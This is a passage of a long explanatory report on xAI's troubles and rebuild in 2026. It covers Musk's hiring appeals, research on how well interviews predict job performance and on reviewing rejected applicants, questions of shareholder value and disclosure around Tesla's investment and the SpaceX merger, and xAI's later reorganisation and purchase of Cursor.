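A handful could easily have gone unnoticed, though. People don't always want to advertise that a company first rejected them, and those who ignored a message had little reason to mention it. Some may also have signed confidentiality agreements. An outsider therefore couldn't tell whether the review was abandoned within a week or led to a few excellent hires. IBTimes UK called Musk's gesture "symbolic" in March, and nothing made public since shows that it became more than that.

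### Three bullet points in May

In May 2026 Musk appealed for talent again, inviting engineers and physicists in a post on X to email three bullet points showing exceptional ability, according to HRD's *Elon Musk is personally hiring for SpaceX. Here's what HR thinks*. The jobs were in SpaceX's AI division, which HRD calls SpaceXAI, the name xAI took in July. Applicants didn't need AI experience. Musk promised to read "all emails that passed a reasonable sanity check" himself.

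Musk didn't explain who or what would do this checking, or how strict it would be. He is famous enough that his invitation could attract an enormous number of emails, so the initial screening might well matter more than his own reading.

DOGE had used the same format in January 2025, when it asked software engineers to send it, on X, their phone numbers and bullet points about their "exceptional ability", Fortune (2025) reported. A month before the apology, Musk had also recommended judging people without their résumés. The May invitation therefore looks more like a return to his usual method than a lesson from xAI's old files.

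Three bullet points are quicker to write than a résumé, direct more attention to what someone has done, and give a physicist with no experience in AI a better chance of being noticed. But anyone can claim an achievement in a sentence, and AI can make it sound impressive. The format also favours people whose best work is easy to summarise. An engineer who spent two years making a system more reliable may have less to put in a bullet point than someone who built a flashy demonstration in a weekend.

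### What HR specialists thought

Both specialists in HRD's article accepted that a chief executive may choose staff personally. Joseph Varner, who has headed human resources at several companies, said he "completely" agreed with Musk's approach. He argued that any founder would want to meet the best candidates, and that a good head of HR wouldn't take it as an insult. A chief executive is usually the last person a candidate meets, he pointed out, but Musk had moved himself to the start of the process.

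Varner also thought the invitation was good publicity. SpaceX was preparing to sell shares at a reported valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, and he believed Musk was using people's fear of missing out to support that figure. Varner was speculating about Musk's motives. Publicity would also be an awkward defence of the invitation during SpaceX's quiet period, although the rules generally allow ordinary business such as recruiting.

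Varner's worry was about what happens after the chief executive has picked someone. "Hiring is a skill," he said, and he named several risks of doing it informally:

- **Pay equity.** If Musk agreed a salary with each person he liked, people doing the same work could end up with very different pay. The company could face legal claims if the differences followed sex or race.
- **Immigration.** An employer has to confirm that each new employee may legally work in the United States. SpaceX also has to follow export rules.
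- **Credentials.** Someone has to find out whether the claims in the bullet points are true.
- **Reputation.** A new employee who turns out to be a liability can embarrass the company, especially one as visible as SpaceX.

An ordinary HR department can deal with most of these issues before a new employee starts. Musk could choose the candidates and leave the salaries, permits and background checks to specialists. He didn't say he would skip those steps, so the invitation is evidence of a possible legal risk, not of a breach. Dave Ulrich, a University of Michigan business professor, favoured this kind of division. He called chief executives the "ultimate owners" of decisions about people, and said HR professionals should provide the information and standards that improve those decisions.

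The initial check could raise its own legal question if software did it, because some US states have begun to regulate AI in hiring. HRD reported separately that xAI was trying to overturn Colorado's law on the subject, with the Trump administration's support.

Varner didn't expect other companies to copy Musk. He thought the approach worked because of Musk's fame, the coming share sale and SpaceX's preference for unusual methods, and that it would make little sense at General Motors or McDonald's. His claim that it "works for SpaceX" is hard to assess, because neither he nor HRD gave any figures for the people Musk had hired this way.

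### Did the invitation replace the review?

Musk does not appear to have connected the March review with the May call for applicants, and HRD's article mentions neither Akis nor the review. The two efforts could have run side by side, since the review began with people xAI had already turned down and the May call was open to new applicants. Needing more applicants in May doesn't show that the review had failed, because xAI had lost so many researchers that it would have had vacancies even if the review had gone well.

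The invitation made the review less important to the people it was meant to help. An engineer whom xAI had ignored in 2024 could now send three new bullet points instead of waiting for Musk or Akis to find the old application.

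## How many good candidates can a review of rejections recover?

A review like xAI's can probably recover some good people, but only a small fraction of those the company missed. In the best-documented case, Google screened about 300,000 rejected applications from software engineers in 2010 and hired 150 of the applicants. The number recovered depends mostly on why the employer rejected people and whether it has since learned anything new about them.

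### Why selective employers turn down good people

A company can reject many excellent candidates simply because it has too few jobs. While Laszlo Bock ran its HR department, Google received about 3 million applications a year and hired 7,000 people, or one applicant in 428, according to Quartz's *Here's why you only have a 0.2% chance of getting hired*. If 1% of the applicants had been excellent, Google would have had to reject 23,000 of those 30,000 people even if its interviews had been perfect.

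Interviews are imperfect, so employers also reject good people by mistake, an error statisticians call a false negative. Employers tend to worry more about the opposite error, hiring someone bad. In *Work Rules!*, Bock warns that a small company can't risk an awful hire, who can poison a team and take up a lot of its managers' time. Bad hires are also easier for a company to notice than good engineers it rejected who went elsewhere. An employer that raises its standards to avoid bad hires will turn away more good candidates too.

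### How well interviews predict performance

Psychologists measure the accuracy of a hiring method by its correlation with later job performance. A correlation of 0 means the method is no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks everyone perfectly.

The most influential recent estimates of how well hiring methods predict job performance come from *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which reanalysed decades of research. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers against set criteria. An unstructured interview is closer to an ordinary conversation. A work sample is a piece of the job itself, such as writing a program.

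| Method | Older estimate | 2022 estimate | Chance of picking the better of two candidates, at the 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |

The last column converts each correlation into the chance that the higher-scoring of two random applicants would be the better worker, assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve. For structured interviews, that chance is 64%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

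Another common way to interpret the correlation is to square it, which gives the share of the differences in performance that the method accounts for. Bock used this measure when he wrote that work samples explain 29% of performance, and structured interviews and ability tests 26% each. The 2022 estimates lower those figures to 11% for work samples, 18% for structured interviews and 10% for ability tests, which puts structured interviews clearly ahead. *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, an article from SIOP, the main American society of workplace psychologists, quotes Sackett as calling the result a "course correction" for the field.

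Not everyone accepts the new numbers, because researchers disagree about a statistical adjustment. Researchers can compare interview scores with job performance only for people who were hired, and most of those people scored near the top. This narrow range of scores makes the correlation look weaker than it would be among all applicants. Researchers usually adjust their estimates upwards to allow for this effect, which is called range restriction.

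Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had adjusted their results too much. Many studies test a company's existing employees, whom the company had chosen in some other way. These employees' scores should vary almost as much as applicants' scores, so the results need little or no adjustment. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, dispute the advice not to adjust in these studies. Other critics object that the new estimates don't account for job complexity, which matters particularly for ability tests. AI research is among the most complex kinds of work, so the 0.31 for ability tests may be too low for xAI.

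The dispute makes little difference for xAI, though, because even at the older estimate of 0.51, the better of two candidates would score higher in a structured interview only about 67% of the time.

xAI used several methods together, which should work better than any one of them if they measure different things. Its coding assessments resembled work samples. The 15-minute call that came first was probably closer to an unstructured interview, the weakest method in the table, and so was Musk's advice to wait for a "wow". A company that uses its least accurate method first will lose some good candidates before it reaches the more accurate ones.

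### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people apply to a company and 500 of them are strong candidates. The company makes offers to 30% of the strong candidates and 1% of the rest. It makes 245 offers in total, 150 of them (61%) to strong candidates. The other 350 strong candidates are among the 9,755 applicants it rejects.

If the company interviews all 9,755 again, with the same accuracy but completely fresh judgement, it makes about 199 more offers, 105 of them to strong candidates. The share of offers going to strong candidates drops to 53% because the first round has already removed many of them. Strong candidates were 5% of the original applicants but are only 3.6% of the rejected ones, while the number of weaker candidates who might get an offer by mistake has hardly changed.

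That case is optimistic, since a second round is rarely independent of the first. If the company rereads the same notes and applies the same standard, it will make the same decisions and recover nobody. More realistically, half of the strong rejected candidates might have a trait that always counts against them in this kind of interview, such as freezing up over a timed puzzle. The second round would then find only about 52 strong candidates. If it still let in 94 others, just over a third of the new offers would go to strong candidates.

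New evidence helps much more. Suppose that since their rejection, 40% of the strong candidates and 2% of the rest have published software or research that impresses a reviewer. That narrows the 9,755 to 328 people, 140 of them strong. If the company interviews only those 328 and judges them as accurately as before, it makes about 44 offers, all but two of them to strong candidates.

| Second look | Offers to strong candidates | Offers to others | Strong share |
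|---|---|---|---|
| Interview everyone again, with fresh judgement | 105 | 94 | 53% |
| Interview everyone again, but half the strong always fail | 52 | 94 | 36% |
| Reread the same evidence the same way | 0 | 0 | – |
| Interview only those with impressive new work | 42 | 2 | 96% |

The last method finds fewer strong candidates than a complete second round, but it requires 328 interviews instead of 9,755. The company could also relax its standard for this smaller group. If it accepted 55% of the strong candidates and 5% of the others, it would make 77 good offers and about nine bad ones.

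The example assumes an unusually accurate hiring process. To accept 30% of the strong candidates with only 245 offers, the company would need a process with a correlation of nearly 0.8, about twice that of a structured interview. With one structured interview at 0.42, it would pick about 58 of the 500 strong candidates instead of 150. Real employers therefore probably miss a larger share of good people than this company does, and for the same reason they are worse at finding them on a second try.

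### Why employers can't count their mistakes

The example is easy to work out because we are told which candidates are strong. A real company finds out how well someone performs only by hiring them, so it never sees how the people it rejected would have done. This missing-outcome problem is why Musk could write that xAI had turned down "many" talented people but would have struggled to say how many.

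Bock recommends that interviewers keep good notes and later compare them with how each new employee is doing. This is sensible, but it only reveals bad hires. A company could have an excellent record by that measure and still reject most of the good people who apply.

Success elsewhere is useful evidence that xAI was wrong to reject a candidate, but not proof. An engineer who does brilliantly at Anthropic might still have done badly at xAI, where the managers and working habits were different. Bock makes the same point about stars who change employers. Nor does a lack of success elsewhere show that xAI was right to reject someone, because a good candidate may never have got a comparable chance.

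Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, found a partial way round the problem. They studied nearly 90,000 applications for professional jobs at a large American company. Some screeners granted interviews more readily than others, and which screener an applicant got was largely luck. Some borderline applicants therefore got an interview only because their screener was lenient. How they fared shows what would probably have happened to similar applicants rejected by stricter screeners.

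The researchers used this and other methods to compare the company's choices with those of different algorithms. An ordinary screening algorithm favours applicants who resemble those who succeeded in the past. It is unlikely to choose someone with an unusual background because its data include few such people, so it never gathers evidence of whether they are any good.

Li and colleagues' alternative treats hiring as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits." A gambler has to decide whether to keep playing the machine that has paid best so far or try others that might pay more. The researchers' algorithm estimates each applicant's chance of success and how uncertain that estimate is, then adds what MIT Sloan calls an "exploration bonus" for applicants about whom the company knows least. An applicant with a middling but very uncertain estimate can therefore outrank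 one with a higher, more certain estimate.

The exploring algorithm chose people who were more likely to be hired after an interview than those the company's screeners picked. It also more than doubled the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected. The ordinary algorithms improved the hiring rate too, but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

However, as Conversable Economist's *The problem of automated screening of job applicants* (2021) explains, the study defined an applicant's potential as the likelihood of being hired if interviewed. This measures whether applicants impress interviewers, not how well they work. The study can therefore reveal mistakes in résumé screening, but not in interviewers' final decisions.

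Anonymous interviews offer less rigorous evidence of the same kind of mistake. A business that arranges them for technology companies says its clients have often hired people they had earlier rejected based on their résumés, after seeing what they could do. One company rejected a candidate's résumé three times before hiring him. However, the business is advertising its own service, and it doesn't say how many such candidates there were.

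### What Google found

Google's experiment is the closest precedent for Musk's review. According to Bock, in 2010 the company ran the résumés of about 300,000 rejected software engineers through a screening system, looked again at 10,000 of them and hired 150 people. *How Google Became The #3 Most Valuable Firm By Using People Analytics*, a 2013 article by the recruitment consultant Sullivan, describes what is probably the same effort under the name Project Janus. Google wrote a separate algorithm for each large type of job to search for top candidates it might have missed.

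Was that a good result? The answer depends on which number one divides by:

- Google hired 1.5% of the 10,000 people it reconsidered. That is about six times its usual rate of one in 428.
- It hired only 0.05% of the 300,000 whose résumés it screened, or one in 2,000. That is about a fifth of the usual rate.

The first comparison makes the programme look better than it was, because an algorithm had already picked out the most promising 10,000 applicants, while the usual rate includes everyone who applied. The second is a fairer guide to how many good candidates were among the rejections. But cost also matters. Software can scan 290,000 unpromising résumés for very little money, and staff had to spend time only on the other 10,000, where the yield was excellent.

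Sullivan reports that Google had "only a 1.5% miss rate". He doesn't define the term, but the figure presumably comes from 150 hires out of 10,000. If so, "miss rate" is misleading, because it sounds as if Google failed to hire only 1.5% of the good engineers who applied. The experiment can't show that, because Google didn't interview all 300,000 again, and the second look could have repeated some of the errors of the first.

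Rejecting the 150 engineers the first time was not necessarily a mistake. *Review resumes*, Google's guide for other employers, explains that they were borderline candidates who had since gained a few more years of experience, and that Google's own needs had changed. Some may not have been ready when they first applied. The experiment therefore supports going back to old applicants more than it suggests that the original rejections were wrong.

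Google evidently thought the idea was worth keeping. In a 2015 interview reposted in techtricktips' *Google's Head of HR Shares His Hiring Secrets* (2015), Bock said a team at Google reviewed rejected applicants again in case the company had missed someone valuable.

### Whom should xAI have called?

The Google case and the invented example both suggest starting with applicants xAI could learn something new about. Someone who applied as a student in 2023 could have had almost three years of professional work to show by March 2026, while someone who applied in February 2026 would have had almost nothing to add.

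xAI's needs had changed too. In 2026 it urgently wanted people who could build coding agents, so an engineer with that experience whom it had rejected for a different job deserved another look, however fair the first decision was.

Applicants who never got past the résumé or the first call were a less obvious opportunity, because each was less likely to be excellent than someone who had reached the final round. But xAI also knew much less about them, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of uncertainty is a reason to interview some applicants. A short work sample would have required little effort and been more informative than another 15-minute conversation.

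The least promising candidates were those who had failed several interviews and done nothing notable since. Some were surely good engineers, but xAI could identify them only by running the same kind of test again.

If xAI had picked out 2,000 promising files and matched Google's 1.5% hiring rate, it would have hired 30 people. Both assumptions are guesses, and xAI in the middle of a shake-up had a harder time attracting candidates than Google did in 2010. But about a dozen senior engineers had left xAI in early 2026, so even 15 good hires would have been a substantial gain for the group that built Grok. The new hires couldn't have replaced the co-founders' experience of leading large projects, unless xAI had also rejected people of that calibre.

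One exceptional person might justify the whole review. According to Sullivan, Google's executives calculated that an outstanding technologist could be worth as much as 300 times an average one. That figure is hard to take literally, but the argument holds with a much smaller one. Ethan He's quick work on Grok Imagine is an example from xAI.

### Why the best might not come back

The strongest rejected candidates are also the most likely to have found a better job. Bock argues that top performers in most industries aren't looking for work because they are enjoying their success where they are. Many of the engineers xAI rejected in 2023 or 2024 would have been well paid at a competitor by 2026, with shares they would lose by leaving.

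Refusals can lower the quality of the people hired through a review as well as their number. In the invented example, the independent second round produced 105 offers to strong candidates and 94 to others. If half of the strong candidates refuse and only a tenth of the others do, the company hires about 52 strong people and 85 others. Strong candidates then make up 38% of the hires, although they received 53% of the offers. Looking for people whom other employers undervalue would reduce this problem, but whatever caused those employers to overlook them also makes them harder to identify.

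Some people also lose interest in a company that has rejected them. *Rejection Communication and Women’s Job-Search Persistence* (Bapna, Benson and Funk, 2021) reports an experiment in which a staffing company randomly varied the reason it gave rejected candidates. Women were less likely than men to apply for future positions after a rejection, but the gap almost disappeared when the company cited "fit" instead of "quality", or gave no reason.

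By that standard, Musk's apology was well judged. He told people that xAI had been wrong about them, which should make a second approach less awkward. Contacting candidates directly also reaches those who would never have applied again. But candidates in the experiment were deciding whether to send another application, which takes little effort, whereas an engineer who heard from xAI in March 2026 had to decide whether to leave a job for a company in the middle of a rebuild.

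Strong candidates become harder to recruit the longer they succeed elsewhere, so xAI would have done better to review its narrowly rejected candidates every six months than to wait three years. Regular reviews would also have let it compare the people it hired this way with its other hires. If the reconsidered candidates had turned out to be just as good, that would have been evidence that xAI's standards were too strict or its interviews were testing the wrong things.

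## What did the admission mean for Tesla and SpaceX shareholders?

By the time Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right", Tesla had paid $2 billion for a small stake in it and SpaceX had bought the whole company with its own shares. Critics asked whether both companies' shareholders had overpaid. Tesla had a paper profit on its stake by June 2026. SpaceX's shareholders had far more at risk, because they had given up a fifth of their company. As of early December 2026, no court, regulator or board inquiry appears to have relied on the post, although one investor group cited it in a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

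### The order of the deals

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 January | Tesla invested $2 billion in xAI at a valuation of about $230 billion |
| 28 January | Tesla disclosed the investment in its earnings report |
| 2 February | SpaceX acquired xAI for shares worth $250 billion |
| 12 March | Musk published the post about the rebuild |
| 12 June | SpaceX's shares began trading |

The Tesla dates come from Electrek, which wrote that the admission came "just six weeks" after Tesla's investment, counting from when Tesla disclosed the investment. Tesla actually invested nearly eight weeks before Musk's post, and the merger came 38 days before the post.

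Tesla bought preferred stock, which usually ranks ahead of ordinary shares if a company fails. The merger converted this into 18.99 million SpaceX shares, adjusted for the May share split (Phillips, 2026, *SpaceX Just Told the SEC What Could Crash Its Stock Overnight*). SpaceX then sold shares to the public at $135 each (*Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering*, 2026). At that price, Tesla's stake was worth about $2.56 billion, 28% more than Tesla had paid five months earlier.

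As Electrek warned, everyone who owned an S&P 500 index fund was "now exposed to this mess" because Tesla is in the index, but the exposure was tiny. Tesla's investment came to about 2% of its 2025 sales, which Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) puts at five times SpaceX's $18.67 billion.

### Where the 20% comes from

Critics of the merger said it had diluted SpaceX's shareholders by 20%. The figure is xAI's $250 billion price divided by the combined company's $1.25 trillion value. Someone who had owned 1% of SpaceX owned 0.8% of the combined company afterwards.

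Dilution alone doesn't reduce the value of a shareholder's stake. One per cent of a $1 trillion company is worth $10 billion, and so is 0.8% of a $1.25 trillion company. The shareholder loses only if xAI was worth less than SpaceX paid. The table below assumes that SpaceX itself was worth $1 trillion.

| True value of xAI | Combined value | Value of the 0.8% stake | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | $1.25 trillion | $10 billion | None |
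| $200 billion | $1.2 trillion | $9.6 billion | 4% |
| $100 billion | $1.1 trillion | $8.8 billion | 12% |
| Nothing | $1 trillion | $8 billion | 20% |

SpaceX's shareholders would therefore have lost 20% only if xAI was worthless, though they could lose more if xAI kept spending SpaceX's cash and never repaid it. If SpaceX's $1 trillion valuation was too high by the same proportion as xAI's, neither side gained at the other's expense.

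Any loss to SpaceX's old shareholders in the merger was a gain for xAI's shareholders, including Tesla. Suppose xAI was worth $100 billion. The stake Tesla bought for $2 billion in January would have been worth about $0.9 billion, and the SpaceX shares that replaced it in February about $1.9 billion. SpaceX's old shareholders would then have covered most of Tesla's overpayment. Tesla's and SpaceX's shareholders therefore had opposing interests in the merger price, although Electrek presents both groups as victims of Musk's dealings.

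### Did the post show that the price was too high?

Critics including Electrek, the short seller James Chanos and the financial journalist Ed Carson concluded from the post either that SpaceX had paid too much or that Musk had known about serious defects and investors hadn't been told. Either accusation could be true without the other.

There were good reasons to doubt the price even without the post. SpaceX had paid about 76 times the AI segment's annual sales, based on its early-2026 rate of $818 million a quarter. Axios points out that those quarterly sales were about a third less than Twitter alone had once made.

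Most of xAI's $250 billion price must have been for what the company might become, which Musk's admission called into question. SpaceX was also buying data centres and computing power, which are useful even if the research team is badly organised, but they explain only a small part of the price. According to SpaceX, capital spending in the AI segment came to $18.8 billion from 2023 to the end of 2025, or about 8% of the price. Adding the $33 billion that xAI had paid for X still leaves nearly $200 billion. Working data centres can be worth more than they cost when computing power is scarce, and SpaceX later rented some of its capacity to Anthropic, but the gap is too large for this to explain most of it.

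Defenders could also point to professional investors. Large firms such as Baillie Gifford welcomed the merger. More importantly, investors paid $135 a share in June, three months after the post became public. SpaceX raised about $85.7 billion from them, according to its *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). This is strong evidence that the admission didn't deter buyers of SpaceX shares. It is much weaker evidence about xAI, because nobody could buy the rockets and the Starlink satellite business without it, and some buyers may have wanted the shares in spite of the AI division.

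The accusation of concealment depends on what Musk knew on 2 February. He reorganised xAI only nine days later and was already unhappy with several products, so he probably knew about some of its problems when SpaceX bought it. But Grok's weaknesses were public. Electrek itself cites results from ARC-AGI, a public set of reasoning puzzles, on which xAI trailed its three main rivals in both performance and cost. The critics would need to show that Musk knew of something worse, hidden from outsiders, and kept it from Tesla's or SpaceX's directors. Nobody has published such evidence. Musk's post isn't enough, because it was a vague remark in a casual exchange and not a valuation of xAI's assets.

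### What SpaceX told new investors

For people who bought shares in June, SpaceX's S-1 was a much better source than Musk's post. It reported separate results for the AI segment, restated as if SpaceX had always owned xAI and X.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First three months of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI segment's operating loss | $4.0 billion | $1.6 billion | $6.4 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Operating profit of the other segments | $0.5 billion | $2.0 billion | $3.8 billion | $0.5 billion |
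| AI segment's capital spending | $0.5 billion | $5.6 billion | $12.7 billion | $7.7 billion |

The 2023 loss must have come mostly from X, since xAI was new and had spent little. By 2025 the AI segment was turning what would have been a healthy operating profit for SpaceX into a loss of $2.6 billion. SpaceX warned that the segment might never become profitable and that Grok's downloads and use could fall at times. Investors who read these pages would have known that xAI's problems went beyond a few badly organized teams.

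SpaceX was vaguer about the staff. It wrote that a tight labour market had already made recruiting harder, "particularly with respect to our AI segment", and that "continued turnover may impact employee morale". It said losing Musk would hurt the company, but according to critics it didn't mention that most of xAI's co-founders had left.

SpaceX came closest to Musk's admission in a risk factor about the AI segment, which it described as "still being fully integrated and optimized". It wrote that it was "putting in place the management team and organizational structure" the business needed, and added, "Many of these steps are not yet complete." That fairly describes a rebuild, in much gentler language than Musk's. SpaceX attributed the work to the merger and to xAI's youth, without blaming earlier mistakes, and called the restructuring "consistent with the maturation process of rapidly scaling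 AI platforms".

Musk said publicly in March that xAI "was not built right", and in June his company told investors that it was maturing. The two statements could both be true, but they would give readers rather different impressions.

SpaceX also warned that Musk's statements could raise or lower its share price. The warning is general enough to cover posts like this one, but it doesn't include what he had written.

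### When is a fact "material"?

US securities law concentrates on material facts and doesn't require a company to disclose everything an investor might like to know. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court defined a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. An omitted fact meets this test if there is a substantial likelihood that disclosing it would have significantly changed the "total mix" of available information. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the court added that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both how likely it is and how much it would matter if it happened.

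The rules are particularly strict for a share sale like SpaceX's. Investors can sue if the S-1 misstates a material fact, or omits one that the rules require or that is needed to keep the rest from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them.

The departure of all eleven co-founders could well meet the first part of the test, because a reasonable investor would want to know that the people who designed a $250 billion company's products had left. The "total mix" part is harder to meet, because newspapers had covered the departures and Musk's post for months. SpaceX could argue that repeating them in the S-1 would have given investors no new information.

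Investors would have a stronger case if they attacked SpaceX's wording. Courts have sometimes found it misleading to describe a risk as only a possibility when it has already happened. SpaceX listed "leadership turnover" among the problems that its AI projects "may" experience, and by June that turnover was nearly complete. But in the same risk factor, SpaceX wrote that it had already made "changes in personnel", which would help its defence.

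Musk's phrase "not built right" is probably too vague to be material by itself. The facts behind it, such as which systems xAI had to replace and what that would cost, would matter much more.

### The complaint to the SEC

SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, made the most direct use of the post. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that the group wrote to the SEC on 16 June, four days after SpaceX's shares began trading, to complain that SpaceX had mentioned neither the co-founders' exits nor Musk's statement about rebuilding "from the foundations up".

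SOC also argued that these events should have led SpaceX to consider an impairment test, in which a company checks whether an asset is still worth the value in its accounts and records a loss if it isn't. SOC found no sign in the filing that SpaceX had considered one for xAI.

This part of the complaint is weaker than it sounds. When a company buys a business that the same person already controls, US accounting rules generally require it to carry over the old book values instead of recording the purchase price. SpaceX accounted for xAI this way. Its total assets were $102 billion at the end of March, including rockets and satellites, so it can't have had a $250 billion asset to write down. An impairment test would have covered the values already in xAI's books, such as those of its data centres. Companies don't record their researchers as assets, and the researchers' departure didn't stop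 the chips from working.

SOC's complaint about disclosure is the stronger of the two and doesn't depend on the accounting. SOC owned no SpaceX shares and had criticised the company before, so it wasn't neutral, but readers can easily check the omissions it listed against the filing. The SEC declined to comment, and SpaceX didn't immediately respond to Bloomberg Government.

SOC said it would check whether the SEC had raised impairment in its questions to SpaceX. The SEC has since released that correspondence, according to the accounting newsletter Deep Quarry. Questions from SEC staff would not amount to an investigation, because the staff review every company's filing before a share sale.

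Before the share sale, Senator Elizabeth Warren had raised broader objections and asked the SEC to delay it (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). In her *Letter to SEC re SpaceX IPO* (2026), dated 9 June, she wanted SpaceX to fill gaps in its disclosures about its valuation and to explain the risks of Musk's control more clearly. The shares began trading three days later.

Musk's control limits what shareholders can do if the rebuild fails. His special shares carry ten votes each, and he can choose the board. Levine, DiNapoli and Frost wrote in *Letter to SpaceX re: IPO*, on behalf of large public pension funds, that SpaceX also reportedly planned to send shareholders' securities claims to binding arbitration. An investor who thought the S-1 was misleading would then have to complain to a private arbitrator, so the absence of a public lawsuit would be weaker evidence that nobody had a grievance.

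### The Tesla shareholders' case

Three groups of Tesla shareholders sued Musk over xAI in Delaware in 2024, long before he admitted that it needed rebuilding. They alleged, among other things, that he had taken a business opportunity that belonged to Tesla by starting xAI, according to the law firm Fenwick. The suits are derivative, which means the shareholders are suing on Tesla's behalf and any money they win goes to the company.

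At a hearing covered in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Tesla Move Sparks Delaware Debate on Lawsuit Jurisdiction*, a lawyer for the shareholders argued that Tesla had lost "billions and billions and billions of dollars" worth of Musk's time to X and xAI. A lawyer for Tesla's other directors replied that the court risked becoming "a corporate nanny" that supervised every business decision.

On 13 April 2026, Vice Chancellor Bonnie David dismissed the suits without deciding who was right, because Tesla's shareholders had voted to move the company to Texas and to require that such cases be heard there (Bloomberg Government, *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move*, 2026). The vote took place on the day the last suit was filed. The shareholders who sued appealed to Delaware's Supreme Court on 13 May (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against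 Musk*, 2026), which appears not to have ruled by early December. If they lose, they can try again in Texas, where the law lets companies restrict derivative suits.

Electrek said Musk's admission added "a new layer" to this litigation. The admission may not help the shareholders much, because they claim that Musk took something valuable from Tesla, and the $250 billion merger price supports that better than a statement that xAI was badly built. His post would be more useful in a suit over Tesla's $2 billion investment, which the 2024 complaints don't cover because it came later. But Tesla's profit on the stake would make harm difficult to show.

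### Can a post on X be fraud?

Musk has already lost one case over casual public remarks. A jury found that he defrauded Twitter's shareholders in 2022 by threatening to walk away from his $44 billion purchase of the company. Law360's *Musk Loses New Trial Bid In Twitter Investor Fraud Suit* reports that the judge refused him a new trial but reduced the verdict. On 23 November 2026 Musk asked an appeals court to overturn it. According to The News International's *Elon Musk takes Twitter fraud verdict fight to US appeals court* (2026), he argued that the shareholders hadn't proved that his announcement caused the fall in Twitter's share price.

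The Twitter verdict shows that an informal remark can create liability. Shareholders in that case said Musk's remarks had misled them into selling too cheaply. But his post about xAI can't have misled Tesla or SpaceX into deals they had already made. At most, it could serve as evidence that he had told them too little beforehand.

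## How was xAI rebuilt after March 2026, and did it catch up?

SpaceX put managers from Starlink into senior jobs at xAI, bought the coding company Cursor for $60 billion in shares, and trained at least two new base models for Grok. By August 2026, Grok was level with OpenAI's best model and two points behind Anthropic's on a leading independent ranking. It probably slipped back in the autumn, when competitors released new models and the testers switched to harder tasks.

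### The new managers

xAI recruited AI specialists from startups but took several of its new managers from SpaceX. Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg came from Cursor in March, and Devendra Chaplot came from Thinking Machines, another AI startup. On 10 April Michael Nicolls, a senior vice president at Starlink, became xAI's president. Anthony Armstrong, the chief financial officer, left in the same reshuffle, so xAI had lost two finance chiefs in about a year.

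In June another Starlink employee, Jack Garabedian, took over the human data team, hundreds of experts who train Grok in subjects from finance to science. Garabedian, an engineer at SpaceX since 2021, replaced Diego Pasini, according to an internal note described in Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). Pasini was a "college-aged engineer" who had been at xAI for a year and a half. Benjamin De Kraker had worked on the same team before he complained about xAI's middle managers.

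Unlike the managers Musk sent to Starlink in 2018, who stayed in the space business, Nicolls and Garabedian moved from satellite internet to language models. They therefore presumably relied on xAI's engineers and the new recruits for technical judgement.

Appointing Nicolls as president partly addressed the complaint that xAI had no formal chain of command. But Musk still outranked him, and neither man seems to have explained which decisions Nicolls could make alone.

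### Who took over safety?

SpaceX does not appear to have named anyone to take over the safety work that Jimmy Ba led until February. But it published more about safety with its later models than with the first one after the rebuild began, so someone was evidently doing at least part of that work by September.

According to handyai's *Model Drop*, SpaceX released Grok 4.5 in July without a model card, a document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, risks and test results. Grok 4.7 got one in September, and it covers the model's safeguards as well as its abilities, according to Cursor's *Presentamos Grok 4.7*. SpaceX also claimed record scores on two tests of whether a model blocks dangerous requests, one for biology and one for hacking (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*).

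These are SpaceX's own results, and they don't address the former employees' complaint about unreviewed changes to the live product. Even a perfect refusal rate on bioweapon requests wouldn't show whether anyone at the company has the authority to delay a release.

### From company to division

In May Musk announced that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company and that Grok and X would form SpaceX's AI division. The change mainly affected management and branding. SpaceX had owned all of xAI since February, and a legal entity survived: by late October the terms of service named SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, a Nevada company. Machine Heart's *Grok Survives xAI Shutdown with 1.5‑T V9‑Medium Model* treated the change as a shutdown, which overstates it.

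xAI laid off about ten more people in May and reorganised the Grok team. A much larger cut came in November, when SpaceX laid off around 60 people who had worked on Grok Imagine, the image and video generator. They were most of the team, according to people familiar with the situation in The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

In February, Musk had divided xAI into four areas, including Imagine and Macrohard. Macrohard had lost most of its known engineers by March. The reorganisation was supposed to suit a bigger company, but it had lasted less than a year in these two areas.

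The cuts left SpaceX focused on coding and office work. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that SpaceX was pitching Grok 4.5 more as a tool for this work than as a public chatbot. That made commercial sense because coding customers bring in more money, but it meant cutting back one of xAI's quicker successes.

### How SpaceX bought Cursor

SpaceX bought Cursor in three steps:

1. On 21 April it obtained the right to buy the company for $60 billion later in the year. If it chose not to, it would pay $10 billion for the work the two companies were doing together.
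2. On 16 June, four days after SpaceX's shares began trading, it announced that it would buy.
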